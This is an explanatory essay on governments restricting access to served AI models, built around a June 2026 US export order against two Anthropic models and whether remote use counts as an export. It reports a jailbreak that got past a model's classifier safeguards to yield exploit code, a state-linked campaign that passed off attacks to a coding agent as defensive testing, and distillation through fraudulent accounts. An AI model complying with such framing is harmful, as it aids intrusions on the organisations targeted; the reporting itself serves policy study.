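# Restricting access to AI models, rather than chips, as a tool of state security policy

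## What it means to control access to a model

Restricting access to AI models is a form of security policy in which a state decides who may use an AI system that runs on its developer's computers. States have long kept militarily useful technology from rivals, and the United States applied this approach to AI in October 2022, when it tightened limits on the advanced chips that China could buy. In January 2025 it issued a rule, since withdrawn, that covered the weights (the files needed to run a copy) of the most advanced models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models already in use over the internet. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the sequence as a move "from chips to weights to models".

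The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through thousands of chips and adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a large file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to those models. These served models run on the provider's computers, and customers get answers over the internet without receiving a copy.

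### One request, there and back

When an engineer in Lyon asks a model served by an American provider to find the fault in a piece of code, her software sends the question and the code, together called the prompt, to the provider's API (the interface through which customers' software submits requests and receives answers). It also sends a key that identifies her account. The request reaches a data centre where chips already hold the model's weights in memory. The provider's system checks the key and may filter the prompt for forbidden uses. The chips then compute an answer a few characters at a time, and the text travels back to Lyon. The provider bills the account and may keep a record. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable so that it could study attempts to get round its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to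 Fable 5* (2026).

Two things crossed a border in that exchange, a prompt and an answer. The chips stayed in their racks. The weights and the source code stayed on the provider's machines, and the engineer never sees either, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. (A provider that rents machines in Europe has sent a copy of its weights abroad, but into its own custody and not hers.)

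Governments draw different legal conclusions from this. Draft Chinese rules of October 2026 cover 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the rules would cover licensing the technology or deploying it on servers abroad, but not foreign use through an API, a website or an app. The American order of June treated access itself as an export, a reading that several legal commentators doubt.

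### Chips, weights and served access compared

Chips have the longest record as a point of control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing them. Training runs need large sites that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them; governments can shut buyers out; and officials can count units of computing power. But refusing a licence stops only future shipments. The target's existing chips keep working, and smugglers bring in more. The London think tank Chatham House, in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), says smuggling is reportedly widespread. It grants that chip controls seem to have limited the computing power of Chinese firms, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model. Where chip controls do work, they work slowly, by preventing the target from training future models.

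A weight file, by contrast, fits on a handful of disks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens published weights to encryption software rather than to centrifuges, because the file spreads instantly and export control works best on things that inspectors can trace. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s but had largely given up trying to control it by 2000, after the knowledge had spread through journals and free software. A developer also cannot recall weights once it has released them, and users can remove the built-in safeguards with further training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes. A control on weights therefore does very little once the file gets out, and in practice it is mostly a duty on the developer to guard the file.

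The provider of a hosted model has to process every request, so it can cut off access by stopping. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts hosted models with fighter aircraft, which are largely fixed once delivered, whereas a provider can keep changing what its model does, who may use it and whether it stays available. Switching off an account or a model technically takes minutes. In June, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving the order. The restriction ended 18 days later.

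| | Chips | Weights | Served access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How fast a control takes effect | New sales stop at once; the target weakens over years | At once, but only if the file has not yet got out | Minutes to hours |
| Whether the state can reverse it | It can resume sales, but cannot take back chips it let go | It can permit release, but cannot undo one | Yes, in both directions and repeatedly |
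| How finely it sorts users | By buyer and destination, until someone resells | By recipient, until someone copies | By account, feature or volume, as far as the provider knows its customers |
| What the target keeps | The chips it owns | A complete working model | The answers it has received |

The entries for served access need qualifying. Lifting a legal ban does not give every user the model back, because the company still chooses its customers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that, the day after Washington lifted the controls, a Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to more talks with Anthropic about gaining access.

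A provider can admit one account and refuse another, or give a customer the model without its most dangerous abilities, but it can sort customers only by what it knows about them. When an order restricted access by nationality, Anthropic cut off everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to tell a customer's nationality. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department reopened Mythos to organisations listed in an annex to its letter, together with their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

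The answers that users keep can also be valuable. A user who has obtained working attack code has it for good. With enough answers, a user can even make something like a partial copy of the model through distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Access to a model can therefore gradually give a user some of what a stolen weight file would give all at once. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled its Claude models, using over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might well reach.

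In testimony to a US commission on China, Lohn (2026) observed that outsiders could not try Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. If that is right, closing the API makes the model's weights more valuable to steal, and so harder to protect.

### How a state imposes a restriction

An export control requires a government licence before a listed item, software or technology goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods and technology with both civil and military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are authorised by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS ordinarily publishes a list entry, or a rule about forbidden uses and users, and each exporter then works out whether its own sale needs a licence.

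BIS can impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and applies to the transactions it lists. It sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, ahead of a general rule that October. The process is fast but can be unfair, because a company's competitor may get no letter, as a lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained. The June 2026 order was an is-informed letter.

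Sanctions ban dealings with named people, companies, sectors or countries, rather than restricting particular items. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The government can tell a provider to stop serving a fully banned customer without first settling whether a model counts as "technology". Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia already reach certain cloud-based services. It also notes that IEEPA, unlike the EAR, bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

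Officials can press a company to restrict access without issuing a legal order. The company weighs their request against its government contracts (the Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google up to $200 million each) and what may follow a refusal. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Anthropic had earlier declined a request to pause its own release, and an official told Axios that this refusal prompted the export control letter (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A company that agrees to an informal request avoids a formal order, but its customers then have no document to challenge in court.

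### Reach beyond the border

A control is extraterritorial when a state applies its rules to conduct or persons outside its territory. Under US chip rules, for example, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the EAR, which includes China and Russia). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that this applies even when the firm itself is located elsewhere.

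A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the idea from shipping chips to using them. It covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to such firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. To enforce such a rule, the US government has to keep track of what a foreign operator's customers are doing.

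A restriction on a served model can work without most of this. The order goes to the provider, an American company, and the engineer in Lyon loses the service without any instruction from an American official. The June order did claim wider reach on paper, covering re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Woodward and Rogoyski connect this to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through. A served model allows both, because every prompt arrives on the provider's machines. The United States keeps this advantage only while the hub stays there. According to Chicago Policy Review, American control is weakest once technology, expertise or model capabilities have spread beyond it.

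### Whom each aim would exclude

The aim officials cite most directly is to deny hostile states help with cyberattacks, weapons and intelligence work. There is evidence that hosted models can give such help. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group, which it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had presented the work to the model as defensive testing. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that fear of Chinese attacks on critical American infrastructure through American models was at least part of the motive for the 2026 restrictions. Denying this help means excluding a small number of well-hidden hackers, intelligence officers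 and front companies that open accounts for them. Citizenship is a poor way to identify them, since a recruited American with a valid account would be just as useful to a hostile state.

Slowing the copying of models means excluding a different group, rival developers and the resellers who front for them. On 23 April 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American systems on an industrial scale, as PBS reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill that would publish the names of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Providers can detect copying from the number and pattern of a user's questions, even though each question may be harmless.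 A laboratory can learn a great deal from thousands of ordinary programming exercises, all of which would pass a filter built to catch requests for attack code.

The remaining aim is bargaining power. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, described a "strategy of leverage" that would use AI exports to extract concessions from other countries. In July 2026 The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* described Trump as arriving at the summit with unusual leverage, because Washington decides which allies get the most cyber-capable models. Leverage works on governments that want the model, have something to give for it and lack a good substitute, which describes allies better than enemies. The state must also be willing to lift its ban, which it can't be if its aim is denial.

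These lists conflict. A European power company cut off for bargaining reasons has to defend its network without the model, possibly against the same hackers the denial aim is meant to stop. An order that bars every foreign national covers the company, the hackers and the distillers alike, but it doesn't stop a distiller who rents an account from an American.

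## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after Anthropic released them. The dispute behind it began over an earlier model, also named Mythos, that Anthropic had announced in April 2026. Several press accounts confuse the April model with the June ones.

### The Mythos of April and the models of June

The April model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack without human help. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general sale and set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software before attackers found the flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the list of recipients grew. It started with 12 American technology and financial firms, and Anthropic then added some 40 American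 software companies in consultation with US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses wanted the same help. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut it off when the government asked. Some news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the episode damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House had threatened such controls a couple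 of weeks before it imposed them, after learning that a foreign recipient of Mythos had, by the White House's account, direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, and customers could use it the same day through Anthropic's API and through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) records. Its main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. A timeline in eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* wrongly lists both models as released to the public that day.

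The government knew that the release was coming. Anthropic says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards beforehand. A person close to the company claimed that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source on Anthropic's side claimed only that the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

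### From a phone call to a letter

The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. While testing Fable 5, its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. Then on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so that day, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

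Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico reporting cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after the 90-minute deadline. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

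### What the letter required

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants case by case, before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He explained how to apply, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and said the requirement would apply until further notice.

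Under the EAR, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, or any entity not organised under US law. Lutnick's order also covered deemed exports, in which disclosing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa therefore lost the right to use the company's own models, while a colleague with a green card kept it. Press reports that the order limited the models to US citizens slightly overstate the restriction.

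Lutnick cited two provisions as his authority. A section of ECRA lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other provision, in the EAR, allows an is-informed letter where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick gave this risk as the reason in his letter, but Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some support in the public record for a concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign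 person worldwide. An Anthropic customer has gone to court to challenge the department's power to issue the order.

Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. The company's other models stayed available.

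Anthropic already barred customers in China, so the letter formally added very little against the countries that Lutnick had named as the danger. The people it newly excluded were allies, foreign residents of the United States and, through the shutdown, Americans. Anthropic had found thousands of fraudulent accounts earlier in the year, which shows that some users evaded the existing ban. But people who lie about their identity can also lie about their nationality, and a licence requirement does not help a provider catch them.

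### Eighteen days

Few people could read the order until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, though Reuters had seen a copy the day before. By then more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, had asked Lutnick to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, with the controls still in place.

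On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had measured every model against one standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem before the order, and who would decide to restore access and by what criteria. ECRA requires an interagency process and public notice when identifying an emerging technology, and the members asked whether Commerce had gone through both.

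Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review. He said the law required none, because is-informed letters do not need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called the White House, but he denied that a call was the basis for the order, which he said rested on an assessment of how risky it was to let the model spread. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body.

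In an interview that Axios posted on 19 June, President Trump said he did not regard Anthropic as a threat to national security, even though the ban was still in force, and that the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

### How the controls came off

People familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg that Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead, according to Fortune (2026), and Lutnick addressed his second letter, dated 26 June, to Brown. Lutnick wrote that he had found safeguards good enough "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model". The letter's annex listed more than 100 organisations, including companies and government agencies, Semafor reported, and the exemption also let Anthropic's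 foreign employees use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5. Releasing Mythos 5 first made some sense. Glasswing partners already had permission to use the model's hacking abilities for defence, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new, and the government knew each organisation by name. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account, so preventing misuse depended on its safeguards.

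Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations. Although the legal controls had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its other partners, including foreign ones, could have access.

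Anthropic described its changes and commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Working with the government, it had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users are notified and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

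The company made four commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests before broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards so that the government can test them independently.
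- It will set up teams for joint research and set aside computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic itself said that some of this work was already under way. None of the measures gives the government a veto over a release, and the company did not specify who would judge whether a model advances the frontier enough to count. Lutnick had been no more precise on 26 June, when he wrote that Anthropic would work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic also repeated that it wanted binding rules, applied equally to all leading developers.

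### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic acknowledges that the bypass worked. It says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. How much this mattered and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it remain in dispute.

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who by then co-chaired a council of presidential advisers on science and technology. He wrote on X that "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. The Miami Herald quoted him as adding, "Dario refused." Sacks said that officials then issued the controls reluctantly and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. *Trump admin says Anthropic's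 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness." A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would not have been issued if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

Anthropic replied on 12 June that the demonstration it had seen revealed a few known, minor flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. By 30 June it had tested this and reported that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. If those results hold, withholding Fable 5 because of this finding did not keep the capability from China, since a Chinese company already offered it.

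Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but some outside opinion supports them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report because Anthropic showed it to her, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This appears to conflict with Kessler's testimony, which attributed the government's assessment of risk to CAISI. But both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a hole in them, and a tester may rate the safeguards highly while thinking the model behind them is dangerous.

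I think much of the disagreement came from how each side judged the jailbreak. Anthropic looked at what it had unlocked, while officials seem to have treated it as a sign of what a better jailbreak might unlock, since Anthropic describes the model underneath Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic had conceded part of the officials' premise, saying that perfect resistance is probably impossible and that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

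But this argument was just as true on 8 June, when the government had tested the model and, as far as Anthropic's sources show, raised no objection. It also doesn't fit how the controls ended, because the new classifier closed one route and left the underlying model as capable as before.

Officials also gave reasons unrelated to Amazon's finding. One told Axios on the first night that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks. That explanation at least fits the length of the ban. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group, how it got in or how officials knew. Anthropic said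 the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The confusion of models matters here because Albergotti describes the model as the one launched in April. The complaint is then about who was on the Glasswing list, and a new classifier on Fable 5 would not address it.

The two accounts of the alleged refusal are closer than they sound. Amodei argued that the bypass was minor, and the models stayed up past the deadline. Anthropic had some warning, because Amazon had told it about the jailbreak before the government called. It is unclear whether officials gave the company enough information and time for its response to count as a refusal. Anthropic says it had an hour and a half and no details.

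### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

The suspicion that the June order reflected a grudge stemmed from an earlier contract dispute. Over the winter, the Pentagon had sought to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but the company insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American business had received before. In March, a federal judge blocked the ban on federal use, calling it "First Amendment retaliation", and in April an appeals court in Washington sided with the military, according to eWeek.

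Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks replied in a post that people who tied the order to the Pentagon dispute were wrong. He said the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the issue "should be easily resolved". A few hours earlier, he had accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (The National, 2026).

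Some evidence suggests that the government singled out Anthropic. Jassy had warned about every leading laboratory, but only Anthropic got a letter. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that other firms were unlikely to face similar restrictions, though Reuters could not verify the administration's plans, according to Business Recorder. However, officials did state a threshold, the capability of Mythos, and said that any later model that reached it would have to go through the government. Two weeks later, OpenAI released its own model in stages at the government's request. The security agencies were also alarmed about the Glasswing list before Fable 5, which explains the order's speed and breadth at least as well as the Pentagon quarrel does.

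I think months of distrust made officials quick to believe the worst about Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't rule out a deliberate plan to punish the company. The most useful evidence would be the comparison that House members asked for, which would measure every leading model against the same standard. If the others fell well short of Fable 5, that alone would explain why officials targeted Anthropic.

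## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export under US law

Lutnick's order could stop Anthropic from serving foreign customers only if serving them counted as exporting something. To apply the order to the engineer in Lyon, who sends a prompt to an American data centre and reads the answer, the government would have to identify a controlled item, show that it went to her, and cite a rule that requires a licence to send it to people like her. No court has decided any of these questions for an AI model. Most lawyers who wrote about the June order doubted that the customer had received anything controlled.

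### The model, its weights and its answers

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is, unless an exclusion applies. Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean an item needs an export licence. A shop can post American pencils, which are subject to the EAR, to France without one.

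Model weights are a file that a developer can send abroad, and Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein warns that those engineers include some of the people best placed to fix the safeguards officials were worried about.

Lutnick's letter named the two models. If Commerce meant the models themselves, and not just their weights or source code, it was treating a model as controlled technology for the first time, according to Mayer Brown. The word "models" appears in the EAR's definition of technology, alongside blueprints and formulae, but the firm traces that wording to at least 1996.

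If "model" in the letter meant the weights, ordinary users could have kept using Anthropic's models. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former senior policy adviser at the Commerce Department, wrote that the letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic, facing criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, read the letter broadly.

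Lutnick's second letter made Commerce's intent somewhat clearer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the passage that exempted listed partners from the licence requirement, "including deemed exports and reexports". Those partners used Mythos 5 over the internet, so they needed an exemption only if Commerce thought such use required a licence.

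### Sending a model abroad or revealing it at home

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (15 CFR 734.13) defines an export in two main ways. The first is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". The second, called a deemed export, is releasing or transferring "'technology' or source code (but not object code)" to a foreign person inside the country. Source code is a program as programmers write it, and object code is the translated version that a computer runs. BIS treats a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an American firm that shows controlled technology to a Canadian programmer in Seattle has exported it to Canada. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule covers tourists, students and diplomats as well as employees.

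If an engineer in Lyon uses a US model, the government would need to point to a transmission from the United States to call that an export, and only the text of the answer leaves the country. If a French student uses the model in Boston, nothing has to cross the border, but the provider must have released technology or source code to her. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, that happens when a foreigner examines an item and the examination "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. A student reading an answer about her thesis learns nothing about the model's weights, architecture or code.

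BIS adopted these definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). As Harvard Law Review notes, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. For example, a foreign visitor who walks past a machine on a factory tour has not necessarily received the technology for building it. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions* adds that theoretical or potential access may not be enough either, because someone must actually reveal the controlled information.

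Using "access information", such as a password or decryption key, to expose technology also counts as a release. A customer's API key resembles a password, but it lets her use the service without opening the file that holds the weights. An Anthropic engineer's credentials may open that file. The legal basis for the order was therefore strongest for the company's own foreign staff and much weaker for the customers whose misuse officials said they feared.

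### What BIS had told cloud companies

BIS had considered remote computing before in three advisory opinions, which are written replies to questions about how the EAR apply. BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

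In 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when its foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers have stored. BIS concluded that it does not, because the provider is not an exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that the deemed-export rule exists to cover people who have not exported anything in the ordinary sense. The criticism is fair and makes the 2011 opinion the weakest of the three for Anthropic's purposes.

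BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the closest match to a model used remotely. It concerned an online store whose customers ran programs on the seller's server and downloaded nothing. BIS found that there was no export of software when a foreign user sent data to the cloud and got the processed data back, which also describes prompting an AI model. Even foreign governments could use certain restricted encryption programs this way without a licence, as long as the server was in the United States. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, described the three opinions as an "effective safe harbor" for cloud companies.

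In its 2014 opinion, however, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" without explaining which technology it meant. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) also stresses that each opinion answered particular facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. An agency can also change its interpretation, although courts normally expect it to acknowledge the change and give reasons. BIS had not withdrawn the opinions by August 2026, two months after the order, when its *Advisory Opinions* page still listed all three.

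### Answers as controlled technology

The government's best argument is that a model's answers can be exports, because customers receive them. ECRA's definition of technology includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could fit it. On this theory, if Fable 5 gave a customer in Lyon the method for building a controlled cyberweapon, Anthropic would have sent controlled technology to France even though the weights stayed in the data centre, just as if one of its engineers had emailed the method.

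The EAR already control certain technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections, but they exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities to people who will fix them. An answer describing a detailed new attack method might therefore need a licence, while a bug report to the software's maker would not.

The theory covers far less than the order did. The EAR use "required" where ECRA uses "necessary", and they limit "required" to the part of the information peculiarly responsible for the controlled capability. General help with programming does not meet that test, and information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify the controlled items the models would help someone develop, produce or use.

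So the government would have to defend the order as a precaution. It could argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and that stopping them all was the only safe course. Rozenshtein accepts that Commerce would need this argument, and notes that it depends on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review objects that Commerce would be controlling answers that do not exist yet, which looks like the potential access that BIS had said was not a release.

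A consulting firm is a useful comparison. If its engineers know controlled technology, the firm needs a licence before they explain it to a foreign client, but BIS does not normally ban all calls from abroad. The government would reply that a jailbroken model, unlike a consultant, cannot be trusted to recognise a forbidden question. This is a reasonable point, but it justifies a precaution only as broad as the failure of the safeguards, and Amazon's bypass had produced working attack code for a single flaw.

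### Distillation as a slow transfer

The government could also argue that a provider transfers a model piece by piece when it lets a rival collect millions of answers and train a copy on them. Anthropic's own complaints about distillation would help support that argument.

Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distilling a model should not make remote use of it a release, by analogy with the exclusion for object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

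This analogy helps the student in Boston more than the engineer in Lyon. The exclusion covers only deemed exports, and a company that sends object code abroad has exported software. For customers overseas, Anthropic would need the simpler argument that a distiller never receives its weights. The distiller trains a model with different weights to imitate the original's behaviour. Export law controls the original weights, and it is unsettled whether giving someone enough of the model's outputs amounts to handing them over.

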